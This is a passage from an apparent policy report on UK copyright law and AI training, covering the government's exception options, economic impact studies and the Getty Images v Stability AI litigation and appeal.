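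These complaints conflict. An agreed technical standard would make opt-outs clearer but also easier to use, so less material would be available for training. It is hard to see how option 3 could have satisfied OpenAI unless few right holders opted out.

A better objection is that option 3 would have let owners block uses that do them no harm. Microsoft gave an example in written evidence to the Lords committee before the March decision. To build its tool for detecting images of child sexual abuse, it copies other people's photographs and turns them into digital fingerprints. A photographer who opts out of AI training probably doesn't object to this, but an opt-out from all data mining would cover it. Microsoft therefore wanted a commercial exception that let right holders opt out only of training generative models.

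Some of Microsoft's other examples are weaker. A retailer that wants to analyse its customers' product reviews could ask for permission in its terms of use, and a media company that wants to fine-tune a model on its own archive needs no exception for anything it owns. An exception is more useful where asking for permission is impractical, as it is for someone checking millions of unknown images.

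### Right holders' objections to the broad exception

Right holders objected to option 2 for the same reasons as option 3, but more strongly. Sony Music Entertainment told the government that the two were the same unless the opt-out worked, and that either would cause "severe economic damage to the creative industries". The government agreed that option 2 carried the greatest risk to licensing income. It also expected more right holders to put their work behind paywalls or block crawlers, which would leave less information freely available.

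A publisher could still have blocked crawlers under option 2, but it might not have been able to sue for copyright infringement if a crawler got past the block, depending on how Parliament defined lawful access. Japan's guidance excludes material that its owner has protected with technical measures, including robots.txt, and a British version could have done the same. That would have restored something close to an opt-out, at least for people who control their own websites.

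The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, argued in a briefing on the government's impact assessment that an exception would cost right holders little. It said that without one, developers would train in countries where they need no licence, so British right holders wouldn't be paid for that training anyway. It added that most licensing deals cover what a service shows its users, and that companies would still want those deals.

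This argument is fairly convincing for the largest models but much less so for fine-tuning. British firms often have to fine-tune models in the UK, so they currently need licences, many of which Option 2 would make unnecessary. Right holders would therefore be most likely to lose payments from the start-ups with the best case for an exception.

### An exception for research or analysis

The case for a focused exception starts from the limits of section 29A, which already lets people mine works for non-commercial research. CREATe's *Copyright and AI* (2025), the Glasgow research centre's submission to the consultation, said a "key obstacle" is that the section does not allow universities to transfer knowledge to each other in partnerships, let alone to companies. Researchers also cannot share their training datasets more widely. Microsoft made a similar point about projects involving universities,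 public bodies and companies, where the eventual aim is often commercial.

Another argument is that copyright should not keep researchers from facts. *The UK's copyright laws will hobble its AI ambitions*, an opinion piece in Times Higher Education, described facts as stored in copyright "wrappers", which researchers need permission to open even though they have no wish to reproduce them. The BioIndustry Association, which represents life sciences companies, told the government that anyone who has lawfully acquired information should be as free to analyse it with software as by reading it.

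Supporters disagreed about how far the exception should go:

- CREATe would widen section 29A to all research before market entry, and then require licences and disclosure of training material. It wanted everything else to remain opt-in, and wanted authors and performers to have a legal right to a share of the licensing income that publishers and producers negotiate.
- The Libraries and Archives Copyright Alliance would keep section 29A open to everyone but give it a broader research purpose, covering partnerships with companies, peer review and checks on accuracy.
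- Emily Hudson of Oxford and James Parish of King's College London wanted reform to support "the genuine advancement of human knowledge", and not "look-alike essays" and images. They suggested clarifying or expanding the existing exceptions for non-commercial research.
- COMMUNIA (2025), which campaigns for the public domain, wanted a general exception for scientific research, including research that produces an AI model. It would accept opt-outs for some commercial mining.

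Some companies came close to this position. One foundation model developer proposed an exception for commercial research alongside option 3, and another wanted stricter conditions for generative uses than for others. Some broadcasters and content distributors were also open to flexibility for AI that performs a task without producing new content.

The research exception that the government outlined in March drew the same distinction. It would let people copy works to develop or use a model "as an analytical tool", but not to generate competing content. A breast cancer screening service, for example, learns from images but reports anomalies, so it does not compete with those images. Nor does an app that identifies fungi. The public-interest version, for uses such as online safety, might also reassure public bodies, some of which told the government they worried about infringing copyright when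 using analytical AI tools.

Analysis is harder to separate from generation when one model does both. A language model fine-tuned on medical papers can spot a pattern across thousands of trials and also write a passable review article. The government's outline partly addresses this by looking at the purpose of the copying. Nobody could rely on the research version to train a general-purpose model, even one that scientists would use, and it would probably not cover AI summaries of online news. Developers would presumably still train foundation models in the United States, so the exception would mostly help British firms that adapt them.

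### Finding drug candidates in journal articles

Suppose a company in Cambridge with 15 employees is looking for a treatment for a rare lung disease. It subscribes to several hundred journals and wants to fine-tune a model on 200,000 articles so the model can suggest compounds worth testing in the laboratory.

The company's scientists may read every article and note which compounds affected which proteins, but software doing the same work has to copy the articles first. Section 29A does not cover this copying because the research is commercial. Commercial mining generally needs the right holder's authorisation unless another exception applies (DLA Piper, 2026), and the exception for temporary copies is unlikely to cover a stored collection. The company therefore needs permission to mine the articles as well as to read them. Some subscriptions may include mining rights, and open-access articles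 often carry licences that allow reuse with attribution.

The law firm Stevens & Bolton's *UK government position on text and data mining* (2026) advised life sciences businesses that they would largely have to agree licences one by one. It added that most have valuable content of their own to protect, so they have interests on both sides. The BioIndustry Association said that uncertain terms of use were a particular problem for the 75% of its members that are small or medium-sized.

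A focused exception would change some of these steps but not others:

| Step | Today | Under a focused research exception |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the subscribed articles and fine-tune a model on them | Needs a licence, unless the subscription includes one | No further licence, if contracts cannot forbid mining |
| Share the collection with a university partner | Needs a licence | Depends on the drafting |
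| Use an AI tool to search the articles and cite them for the company's scientists | Needs a licence if the tool copies them | Allowed for research |
| Train a model to write reviews that compete with the journals | Needs a licence | Still needs a licence |
| Sell the model | Depends on the terms of the training licence | Depends on the drafting; CREATe would require licences |

Contract terms matter most for the company. Section 29A already overrides terms that forbid mining. If the new exception did the same, the company could mine everything it subscribes to, and publishers could respond only by charging more for access. If it did not, a publisher could ban mining in the subscription contract and sell mining rights separately, much as it does today. The UK government wrote that right holders could manage access "through a contract, subscription, or other means", but did not say whether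 a contract could also forbid mining by people who already have access.

The exception's wording on generative AI would also matter. A drug discovery model may be generative in the technical sense, because it proposes molecules that nobody has made. An exception that excluded "generative AI" would then exclude the company for no good reason, since a new molecule does not compete with a journal article. The government's suggested test, whether the output competes with the copied works, would allow the company to use the exception. However, publishers would have trouble checking compliance. If the company's scientists started reading the model's summaries and cancelled some subscriptions, outsiders would find it difficult to tell why.

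### When a research model goes on sale

Right holders' most specific objection is that people could train models under a research exception and sell them later. A university team might copy thousands of textbooks for research, train a tutoring model on them, and then found a company to sell it. The textbook publishers would receive nothing for the training, and their customers might buy the tutor. RELX, the journal publisher, had already asked for guidance on such cases under section 29A. The problem would grow if the exception covered research that was commercial from the start, because selling the result would then be the normal aim.

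CREATe's proposal addresses this, since the tutoring company would need licences before it went to market. It also lets researchers find out whether an idea works before they pay for licences. But the company would be negotiating after it had spent its money, and one large publisher could hold up the launch by refusing a licence. Start-ups might find that riskier than paying earlier.

"Market entry" is also harder to apply as a test to drugs than to software. The Cambridge company could use its model privately for ten years and sell only the medicine, and it isn't obvious whether the publishers should be paid when the medicine goes on sale, or at all. The test is also difficult to apply when a university releases a model for free and a company builds a product on it. CREATe acknowledged that copyright is hard to enforce against models that people train on their own computers before commercialising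 them.

The government's rule against competing content would stop the tutoring model, or at least require its developers to get licences. It would protect journal publishers less, because they could lose the fees that drug companies pay for mining rights even if nobody sold a model. The government expected a focused exception to reduce licensing income less than the broader options would.

On balance, the case for the focused exception is stronger. It fits the argument about facts more closely than option 2 does, and it would help firms that are less able to train abroad. But it would not help a British start-up that wants to build a general chatbot, so it would not meet OpenAI's request or fully meet the Startup Coalition's.

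### The technology sector's response to the March decision

techUK's *A reset, not a retreat, on AI copyright* (2026), published the day after the announcement, was less cheerful than its title. The trade association wrote that the government had "effectively parked" the discussion of data mining in favour of narrower subjects, such as labelling and digital replicas, where it hoped to make progress. It doubted that ministers would find agreement on those any easier. It wanted the UK "to at least match" the fair use rules or data mining exceptions of its competitors, and hoped that both industries would use the pause to work out practical steps.

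The CCIA responded more angrily. In CCIA (2026), Matthew Sinclair, who runs its London office, said the UK had "the worst copyright regime for AI training of any major economy" and that the planned work on transparency and labelling might make it worse. The first claim is overstated, since Australia ruled out a data mining exception in October 2025 and neither Canada nor India had one when the UK government published its report. Sinclair's comparison with Japan, the EU and the United States is more accurate, although the scope of American fair use is still in dispute.

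Sinclair asked ministers to "return to a meaningful compromise", and techUK asked for "a workable way forward". Neither statement mentioned option 2. The CCIA and techUK both presented foreign rules as better than the UK's. The CCIA included the EU's rules, which are close to the option 3 that OpenAI had rejected a year earlier. With option 2 ruled out for now, an exception with an opt-out may appeal to much of the industry more than it did during the consultation.

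The sector also now talks less about AI developers and more about others who analyse data. Microsoft told the Lords committee about teachers who use AI to plan lessons and banks that search the web for information on borrowers. It also commissioned Public First's *Why text and data mining matters for Britain’s businesses*, which surveyed 1,000 companies and estimated that about a million UK businesses already use data mining. Copyright rules do affect more than chatbots, but if a million businesses are already mining data, the present law isn't stopping them, whether because they have permission, rely on existing exceptions or take the risk.

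OpenAI, Microsoft and the Startup Coalition do not appear to have changed their requests since the decision. The law firm Osborne Clarke told its clients in *Opted out* (2026) that all options remained open, which is true in the sense that ministers have not permanently ruled any out.

The government is still studying the focused exception, but Stevens & Bolton noted in March that it had proposed no concrete next steps. None of the six questions in Caroline Dinenage's October letter was about a new exception. As of early December 2026, ministers do not appear to have published draft wording, a call for evidence or a timetable.

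## What changing copyright law would do to the UK economy

Both industries claim that their preferred copyright rules would make the UK richer, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how any of the four options would affect the economy. The impact assessment that the UK government published with its March 2026 report described each option's likely effects but put no monetary value on them and named no preferred option, because the evidence and the position abroad were changing so fast. In December 2024, the government had used an earlier assessment to support its preference for option 3, the exception with an opt-out. If ministers propose a new law, they will have to publish a full assessment with it.

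### Two versions of the status quo

To judge an option, the government has to compare it with what would happen under the present law. Nobody knows how the market for AI licences will develop, so the UK government used two versions of the status quo. They differ in what happens to works that are openly available online:

- In a limited licensing market, developers go on training in countries with more permissive rules and rarely pay for such works.
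- In an expanding licensing market, foreign court rulings, new laws or better blocking tools lead developers to pay for more of them.

Take a British news site that is free to read. In the limited market, an American developer copies its articles in the United States without paying, so a new UK exception would cost the site little. In the expanding market the developer pays for the articles, and a UK exception would let it avoid paying by training in Britain. Each option therefore has different effects in the two markets:

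| Option | Limited licensing market | Expanding licensing market |
|---|---|---|
| 1: licensing in all cases | Could add most to right holders' income, if developers keep offering their models in the UK | Adds less, because developers are already buying more licences |
| 2: broad exception | Little change for large developers, which train abroad; some help for UK firms | Larger loss of licensing income, but a larger boost to AI investment |
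| 3: exception with opt-out | Little effect on growth | Could reduce licensing; more AI growth, unless many right holders opt out |

Presenting different versions is more honest than giving a single forecast. But the government did not say how likely each version is, so a minister cannot use the assessment to work out which option is likely to turn out better.

### Effects on right holders, developers and users

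The UK government expected licensing to grow under option 0, which would leave copyright law unchanged, with the most valuable deals going to large right holders. It also noted that copyright helps creative businesses borrow money. For example, Coutts, a private bank, accepts scripts as security for loans.

Option 1 would give right holders more bargaining power but would not make each negotiation cheaper, so owners of large catalogues would gain most. Developers would have to pay for licences and for disclosing their training material, which would be hardest for small firms. Users might trust fully licensed models more, but could face higher prices and less choice.

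What AI developers spend on data now is a poor guide to how prices would change, or how much developers would pay, if they had to license everything. The government noted that the global market for AI training datasets was worth £2.2 billion, about 1% of the £197 billion invested in AI in 2024, and inferred that data is not a major cost. But the figure is low partly because developers have taken so much of their data for free.

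Option 2 would help the AI sector most and reduce licensing income most. Its effect on the whole economy depends on whether the companies that stop paying are British or foreign. If a British start-up stops paying a British publisher, the money stays in the country and both save the cost of negotiating, but if an American company stops paying, the UK loses the income. The government expected most of the lost revenue to go to foreign firms.

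If creators earn less, they could also produce less new work for AI developers to train on. The government cited a theoretical model by the economists Yang and Zhang, in which weak copyright improves AI while existing data is plentiful but holds it back once developers need new material.

The evidence that exceptions attract investment is thin. The government cited American research which found that technology and hardware firms spend 5.25% more on research and development in countries with fair use rules. The gap is modest, and those countries may differ from others in many ways besides copyright.

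Right holders would face the highest compliance costs under option 3, and the government could not say whether their income would rise or fall. It thought option 3 would make the UK more attractive to developers than it is now, but less attractive than option 2 would.

### Why the headline totals mislead

People in this dispute often compare the sizes of the creative industries and the AI sector. The UK government put the creative industries' contribution to the economy at £146 billion in 2024, nearly 6% of the total, and the AI sector's at about £12 billion, both measured as gross value added (GVA). This comparison makes an exception look like a risk to a large industry for the benefit of one a twelfth of its size.

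But £62 billion of the creative total comes from IT, software and computer services, a category that includes AI developers, so much of the AI sector is counted on both sides of the comparison. Without that category, the creative industries come to £84 billion, including £24 billion from advertising and marketing. In *Britain seems to have taken the worst possible position on the AI/copyright debate*, an essay in favour of allowing training, O'Malley notes that the cultural sector makes up only 1.4% of the economy under a narrower official definition.

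The AI figure is also imprecise. Ruth Towse, an economist formerly at Bournemouth University, reports that companies specialising in AI contributed only £2.2 billion of it in 2024 (*Cost Benefit Analysis, copyright law and AI*). The rest came from firms that also do other work.

Even accurate totals would not show how much each sector might gain or lose. Towse reproduces an official projection that AI will affect £34.2 billion of creative output in 2030, or 22% of the total. The share is 65% in publishing and 9% in music and the performing arts. But the projection includes the effects of competition from AI products as well as unlicensed copying, and UK copyright law could change only part of the combined effect.

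The government also projected that the AI sector would contribute between £20 billion and £90 billion in 2030. It took the 2024 figure and assumed growth of 10% to 40% a year, based on earlier technologies from railways to mobile phones. Towse calls projections from two years of data "questionable, to say the least". This criticism is not quite accurate, because the growth rates came from the older technologies and not from the AI sector, which grew 79% a year from 2022 to 2024. But the range is too wide to be much help, and the projection does not separate the contribution that depends on copyright from the rest.

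The largest figure in the assessment is £55–140 billion, the possible gain in 2030 from AI adoption across the whole economy. The government derived it from an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to UK productivity growth. The figure is the total gain from using AI, not the effect of changing copyright law. If a change in the law raised or lowered that gain by 1%, that would be £0.55–1.4 billion a year, but nobody knows whether 1% is too high or too low.

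The CCIA, a technology trade body, argued in its briefing on how to assess the options that an exception mainly changes where companies train models. It therefore considered the wider benefits and harms of AI relevant only to policies that affect whether people in the UK can use the models. On that view, much of the £55–140 billion is relevant mostly to option 1 and not to options 2 and 3.

### Whether option 1 would drive AI models out of the UK

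Under option 1, a developer that trained its model abroad would have to weigh the cost of UK licences against its expected UK earnings, and might release the model in the UK late or not at all. If it did not release the model there, right holders would receive nothing extra.

The UK government had one example of a developer withholding an AI model because of regulation. In 2024 Meta cancelled the EU release of a version of its Llama model, citing unpredictable European regulation. However, the government had seen no withdrawals in response to the EU's transparency rules.

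Neither case is a good guide. Meta was complaining about regulation in general. The EU's rules are much lighter than option 1 because they don't require a licence for every work. The EU is also a larger market, so a company that accepts its rules might still decide that the UK isn't worth the trouble.

Think tanks disagree about how much restrictive copyright law would harm AI in the UK. Onward's *Permission to learn* predicts "an exodus of top AI companies, talent, and investment" if the UK becomes a harder place to train and use AI than the EU. The Centre for British Progress also expects that requiring licences in all cases would seriously harm AI adoption, but the Social Market Foundation thinks adoption will continue whatever the UK does about copyright. The government would need data on licensing costs and developers' UK revenue to decide between these views, but it had little of either.

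In its impact assessment, the government warned that compulsory licensing would slow growth if licences cost a lot relative to what developers earn in the UK, but it did not say that they would. O'Malley overstates this warning by reading the assessment as concluding that compulsory licensing would be bad for the economy.

The risk probably depends on how strict option 1 is. Large developers already have to meet the EU's disclosure rules, so similar UK rules should not drive many away. Requiring a licence for every work would be riskier. The government thought that checking all the data in a dataset would probably be too expensive to be commercially viable, and some developers might be unable to comply at any reasonable price.

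### Whether copyright keeps AI development out of the UK

The UK government wrote that the present law "effectively prohibits" the training of foundation models in the UK. It knew of no frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) that had been trained in a British data centre. Even Stability AI, a London company, says it trains entirely abroad, according to Onward. Copyright could explain this, but so could expensive electricity or a shortage of computing power.

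The UK does worse in figures on "notable models" from the research group Epoch AI. UK-based companies developed around 11% of these models in 2010–14, around 3% in 2020–24 and none in 2025. Copyright law cannot explain this fall by itself, because the UK changed its data mining rules only once in that time, relaxing them in 2014 with an exception for non-commercial research. The existing restrictions may have begun to matter more as developers started training on much of the web. But computing power and energy also became more important over the same period, so the trend does not show which factor was responsible.

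The count also depends on how Epoch AI assigns companies to countries. The government describes Google DeepMind as a UK-based firm that has produced frontier models but trained them abroad, so the count of zero for 2025 presumably means that Epoch AI credits the firm's work to another country. Frontier development, as opposed to training, contributed about £2 billion to the UK economy in 2024. Much of that work, such as designing systems, involves little copying.

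Surveys of companies suggest that copyright is a fairly small concern. About one in three British AI start-ups were reportedly considering relocation in 2025. More than 25% cited better funding and a larger market, while a little over 10% cited regulation, which covers much more than copyright.

The Office for National Statistics asked businesses of all kinds what was preventing or delaying their use of AI. Only 3% named regulation, and 37% of those, or about 1% of all firms, specified copyright risk. Public First's survey for Microsoft found that 39% of firms with specialised data mining tools saw legal risks as a barrier to further AI adoption. That figure covers a narrower group of firms and all legal risks, not just copyright.

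The 1% figure is good evidence that copyright isn't holding back ordinary users of AI, who made up 25% of British businesses by December 2025, up from 16% that January. But a shop that uses a ready-made chatbot has no reason to think about training data, so the figure is poor evidence about developers, who copy works to train AI.

Copyright is probably enough to keep large-scale commercial training on web content out of the UK, because few big companies would openly take the legal risk. Removing that risk would probably not be enough to attract such training. The government said that a British frontier model would also require lower energy costs, among other changes. The UK AI sector's output more than doubled in 2024 under the existing law. There is less evidence about how copyright affects fine-tuning and smaller specialist models.

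### What the commissioned studies assume

Three studies put numbers on the case for an exception. The most transparent is Europe Economics' *Estimating the impact on investment of a commercial TDM exception* (2025), which the CCIA paid for. It estimated that without a commercial exception, UK investment in AI and other data mining would be £1.0–2.0 billion lower in 2025. Most of this came from a short calculation:

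1. Global AI investment would reach $320 billion in 2025. The UK's usual share is 2%, or $6.4 billion.
2. About 67.5% of that, or $4.3 billion, would rely on public data that might be under copyright.
3. Without an exception, this part would either stay at its 2024 level of $3.2 billion or fall by 40% to $1.9 billion.

The gap is therefore $1.1–2.4 billion, and smaller losses in research, finance and healthcare make up the rest. The result depends almost entirely on the third step. The lower estimate assumes that growth stops. The higher one comes from a survey of 500 people in the UK's AI sector, which the CCIA also commissioned. The 67.5% comes from the same survey.

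Survey respondents estimated that, on average, about 60% of AI work would stay in the UK if developers could not train on public data without risking a breach of copyright. But developers in the UK already faced that risk, and the investment was there anyway. Europe Economics anticipated this objection, arguing that some investors may have been counting on a future exception and would leave if ministers ruled it out. That is possible, but the respondents also had a stake in the answer.

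Public First's estimates were much larger. It predicted that AI would contribute £510 billion to UK GDP in 2035 under a broad exception and £290 billion if developers needed licences for all copyright content, a difference of £220 billion. Under an exception with an opt-out and transparency rules, the contribution would be £60 billion smaller than under the broad exception.

These losses come largely from assumptions about access. The licensing scenario assumes that British businesses get new models later than businesses in the EU, and that even everyday AI tools perform worse because they can use less outside data. That might happen under a strict version of option 1, but foreign models are widely available under the present law, so the £220 billion is not the cost of what ministers decided in March 2026. Public First also left out any extra licensing income for right holders, saying it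 was unlikely to make up the loss.

The Centre for British Progress compared AI investment in the United States with investment in the UK and the EU. It assumed that the other obstacles to investment would disappear, according to CCIA's *Oliver & Ohlbaum’s attack on UK AI sector research* (2026). CCIA defends this assumption by arguing that the government was trying to remove them. The assumption makes the Centre's estimate an upper limit on what an exception could achieve. The comparison with the EU also complicates the estimate, because the EU has a commercial exception but less investment than the United States.

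Right holders commissioned a critique of the three studies but no estimate of their own. The consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum reviewed the studies against the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising policies, for the News Media Association, the Publishers Association and Publishers' Licensing Services. It found that none showed a net gain to the UK, according to the News Media Association's *Big Tech ‘Fantasy Economics’* (2026). It also found that they left out the growing market for licences and losses to the creative industries, and did not explain why copyright matters more than skills, energy or computing power.

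The CCIA replied the same day. It said that the Green Book sets a standard for a government's full appraisal, and that a study may reasonably look at one effect. This is a sound defence of Europe Economics, which estimated only the effect on investment, but a weaker one of Public First, which recommended a policy and dismissed the effects it had not measured.

The CCIA also pointed out that every licensing deal in the critique involved at least one American organisation, although American developers rely on fair use. So licensing can exist alongside a permissive law. But American courts have not settled how far fair use goes, and some developers may be buying licences to avoid being sued. A clear British exception would give them less reason to buy licences.

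Researchers at the University of Cambridge largely agreed with the critique. Ann Kristin Glenster, the lead author of their policy report, said nobody had yet made the business case for an opt-out regime that would help the creative industries grow.

### The unpublished study and the missing data

In 2025 the culture department hired an economic consultancy to compare, in pounds, the costs and benefits of the four options up to 2035. The government has not published the study. Towse, who had a minor role in it, writes that the department considers it "sensitive" and asked her not to reveal its conclusions. Her broad summary is that stronger protection for the creative industries goes with slower economic growth.

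Towse is sceptical of this apparently strong support for an exception. The consultants expected AI to grow faster than the creative industries, so any rule that favoured AI was likely to rank above the alternatives. A survey for the study found that consumers prefer creative work made by people, and she considers their reaction to AI products the greatest uncertainty. She also doubts that cost-benefit analysis suits copyright, because it counts harm to creators only through their lost income and spending. Publishing the study would at least let both industries check its assumptions.

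Several kinds of data would narrow the argument:

- What it would cost to license a typical training dataset, and how much developers earn in the UK. Together these would show how likely companies are to withdraw models under option 1.
- Where British firms fine-tune their models, how they get the data, and how many projects they have moved or dropped because of copyright.
- How much right holders earn from AI licences, broken down by who pays and whether the work was openly available online.
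- Whether AI firms in EU countries began to do more training after the EU's exception took effect, compared with similar firms in the UK.

Investment records for 2025 would also partly test Europe Economics' forecast. The UK did not introduce an exception that year, so if the forecast is right, investment that relies on data mining should have stagnated or fallen. Strong growth would count against the forecast, but weak growth could have other causes.

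The UK government promised some of this evidence in March. It said its next AI Sector Study would examine how copyright affects developers, particularly in fine-tuning, and that a survey of AI adoption would also cover copyright. It had also commissioned research on how creative businesses license their work and use AI. This may be the study Towse describes. The assessment gave no publication dates, and no copyright findings from this work seem to have come out by early December 2026.

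## Whether UK copyright law reaches models trained abroad

Developers train most large models outside the UK, so a new exception may matter less to a British photographer than whether UK copyright law applies to foreign-trained models brought into the country. If it does, developers can no longer avoid a British right holder's refusal by training abroad.

The main test case is Getty Images v Stability AI. Getty, which licenses photographs and video, sued Stability AI, the British company behind the AI image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty lost its copyright claim in the High Court in November 2025 and took the case to the Court of Appeal a year later.

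### Importing an infringing copy

Under UK law, making an unlawful copy is primary infringement, while importing, possessing or dealing in infringing copies is secondary infringement. A British film company cannot use UK law against an overseas factory that presses pirated DVDs, but it can sue the importer. Getty wanted the court to treat Stable Diffusion much like the DVDs.

Under sections 22, 23 and 27 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the owner has to prove four things:

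1. There is an "article", a word the Act does not define.
2. The article is an "infringing copy". For an imported article, the test is whether making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.
3. Someone imported it other than for private and domestic use, or dealt with it in one of several other ways, such as possessing it in the course of a business or distributing it.
4. That person knew, or had reason to believe, that it was an infringing copy.

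A crate of DVDs easily meets the first two conditions. An AI model meets them less clearly, because it is a file of numbers that arrives over the internet and may contain none of the pictures its developer copied.

### What Getty claimed and what it dropped

Getty sued Stability in January 2023. Stability had used subsets of LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion image links with captions, and admitted that at least some of the training pictures came from Getty's websites. Getty claimed that Stability had infringed copyright by training the model, bringing it into the UK, and producing certain images with it. It also alleged that Stability had infringed its database rights and trade marks and had committed passing off, which means misleading customers about who is behind a product.

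Shortly before closing arguments in June 2025, Getty dropped three of these claims, according to the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025):

- Training: Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK. Stability said the work took place on Amazon cloud servers abroad.
- Outputs: Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the images in dispute, so Getty already had most of what it could have won.
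- Database rights: this claim depended on the other two.

The court therefore never decided whether training on copyright works in the UK without a licence is lawful. The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, made no finding on where the training happened. In a December 2025 High Court ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, she formally dismissed the training, outputs and database claims. She also required the order to record that Getty had abandoned these claims, so that nobody could later say the court had ruled on them.

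Getty won part of its trade mark claim because some early versions of Stable Diffusion produced images with imitations of the watermarks used by Getty and its iStock site. Smith found infringement in a few examples, but called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope" because she could not tell how often this had happened. There was no evidence that any UK user had generated a watermark with the later models. This part of the judgment does little to help a photographer with no registered trade mark.

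### Why the model was an article but not an infringing copy

Stability argued that an article has to be a physical object. Smith disagreed, because the Act counts storing a work "in any medium by electronic means" as copying. When the Act was passed in 1988, those media were floppy disks and magnetic tape. But courts usually read old statutes to include new technology, and she thought cloud storage was within the Act's purpose. She reasoned that authors would otherwise lose protection whenever someone dealt in electronic copies by electronic means.

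The second condition decided the case. Getty argued that the legal test is how someone makes an article, and that nobody could have made Stable Diffusion without copying pictures. It did not claim that the model contained its photographs. Getty relied on Sony v Ball, a 2004 case about a memory chip that held a copy of Sony's work for a fraction of a second. The judge there said that an article becomes infringing "because of the manner in which it is made".

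Smith, by contrast, reasoned that because the chip was an infringing copy only while it held the copied data, an article that has never held a copy cannot be an infringing copy. She described Stable Diffusion's weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

Both readings have awkward results. Getty's reading means a model could be an infringing copy of a photograph without containing any of it, and that principle is hard to limit. Few people would call a car a copy of the pirated software used to design it. Smith's reading allows a company to copy millions of photographs abroad and then distribute the resulting model in Britain, an objection that Getty's barrister, Lindsay Lane, pressed. Smith replied that Parliament cannot have meant to include a model that is not an infringing copy, which comes close to assuming the answer. Smith's argument from the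 wording is better, because the Act says "infringing copy" and defines copying as reproducing the work.

Smith also ruled on the other two conditions in case an appeal court disagreed with her. She found that downloading the model to a UK computer counted as importing it, and that there might have been millions of downloads. Stability had distributed several versions through Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Stability also knew that the training data came from the web without the owners' consent. Staff said in an internal chat in June 2022 that they expected "a ton of noise" about this even if it turned out to be legal.

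Getty accepted that none of this applied to DreamStudio, Stability's online service. DreamStudio runs on servers abroad, and its users receive images but never a copy of the model. Smith said that providing remote software in this way could never be secondary infringement. The same reasoning would protect a chatbot that an American company runs from American servers. A ruling could therefore restrict the foreign-trained models offered to UK users, as World IP Review reported during the trial, but only those that users download.

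### Memorisation and the Munich ruling

Smith's decision rests on the model containing no copies, so it may not protect a model that has memorised some of its training data. A model that has memorised an image can produce a near-identical one. Image models, like text models, are more likely to memorise items that are repeated in the training data. Training on the same data for too long also makes memorisation more likely. Unusual pictures are also more likely to be memorised, because they share few patterns with others.

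The technical experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can do this. But one of them, Professor Brox, pointed out that the full dataset takes up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of the early versions fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file, which is less than one byte per picture. A file that size cannot hold the whole dataset, although it could hold a small number of memorised pictures. Getty had no evidence that the model had memorised any of its works.

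The Munich Regional Court reached a different result the same month in GEMA v OpenAI, the case about memorised song lyrics. It ruled for GEMA, the German music rights body, as noted in Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026*.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Smith held that a model containing no copy of a work is not an infringing copy, and the Munich court held that a model can contain a copy. A British songwriter who showed that a downloadable model had memorised her lyrics could try to use both rulings, and Smith's broad reading of "article" would help her. She might also have a simpler claim, since downloading the model in the UK arguably copies the lyrics there.

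However, English courts do not have to follow the Munich court, and they might decide that such a model generates the lyrics afresh each time. An argument based on memorisation would also rarely help a freelancer whose picture appeared only once in the training data.

### The appeal

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on all its copyright grounds on 16 December 2025. She called the issue a pure question of law on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ", and noted that no court had considered it before. She refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings.

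The lawyer Jewson (2025) explained in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the central issue is whether a model must store an actual copy of a work to be an infringing copy. Fairhurst (2026) writes in *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* that Getty's concessions at trial make its task harder. Getty can hardly rely on the Munich court's reasoning because it accepted that the model contains none of its works.

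Stability could also win if the court decides that an article cannot be intangible. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) thought Stability would probably ask the court to reconsider this question. The firm said the argument would be stronger if the judges agreed to look at what ministers and others told Parliament when it debated the 1988 Act. Smith had refused to do so because she did not find the Act ambiguous.

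The Court of Appeal heard the case in November 2026, and the BPI intervened on the issue of offshore training. The record companies it represents have much the same interest as Getty, because an American developer can copy their recordings on American servers. The court had apparently not given judgment by early December. Whoever loses can seek permission to appeal to the Supreme Court.

### What each ruling would mean

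Suppose an American developer copies a British photographer's pictures in the United States and trains an image model on them. A design firm in Bristol then downloads the model and runs it on its own computers.

| Court of Appeal's decision | The photographer | The design firm |
|---|---|---|
| Upholds Smith's reasoning | Has no UK claim over the training, unless she can show that the model contains her picture | Can use the model, with some risk if it has memorised works |
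| Rules that an article must be physical | Cannot claim secondary infringement over a download, even if the model has memorised her picture | Has less to fear, although downloading memorised works could still be copying |
| Agrees with Getty | Can sue those who import the model or deal in it commercially, if she proves the other conditions | May be liable if it knew, or had reason to believe, that the model was an infringing copy |

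If the firm used the same model through a website hosted abroad, none of these decisions would make it liable for secondary infringement. A win for Getty could therefore push British businesses from downloadable models to services that large companies run from overseas. Start-ups that fine-tune downloaded models in the UK would suffer most. They could not claim ignorance for long, because a well-publicised ruling would give most firms reason to check how a developer had trained a model.

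A win for Getty would also make a UK exception far more valuable to developers. An imported model is an infringing copy only if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. If Parliament had allowed commercial training by then, making the model in the UK would have been lawful, and so would importing it. Under option 3, the exception with an opt-out, this would probably depend on whether the copyright owner had reserved their rights. An opt-out could make a model trained in California an infringing copy, at least if people download it in the UK.

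A photographer would still need evidence that a developer had used her work. Stability agreed not to dispute that it had used 17 sample works, and LAION's list of links is public, but few developers make use this easy to prove. The published descriptions of Stability's later XL models no longer covered how the company had trained them. Ownership can also be hard to prove. Getty could not prove that it owned two photographs of storm clouds over a cricket ground in Australia, and seven of the sample licences it relied on were not exclusive. A freelancer who took the picture herself would usually find ownership easier to prove.

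It is also unclear what she would win. The trial was only about liability, and Taylor Wessing noted that the parties had not explored in much detail what would follow from a finding of infringement. A court might stop a company from distributing the model or award damages, but nobody has settled how much one photograph among billions is worth.

The appeal cannot decide whether unlicensed training in the UK is lawful, because Getty abandoned that claim. It also cannot decide how far the existing exceptions cover training or when an AI-generated image infringes copyright. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* makes this general point in its title.

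### The proposal to make UK rules a condition of market access

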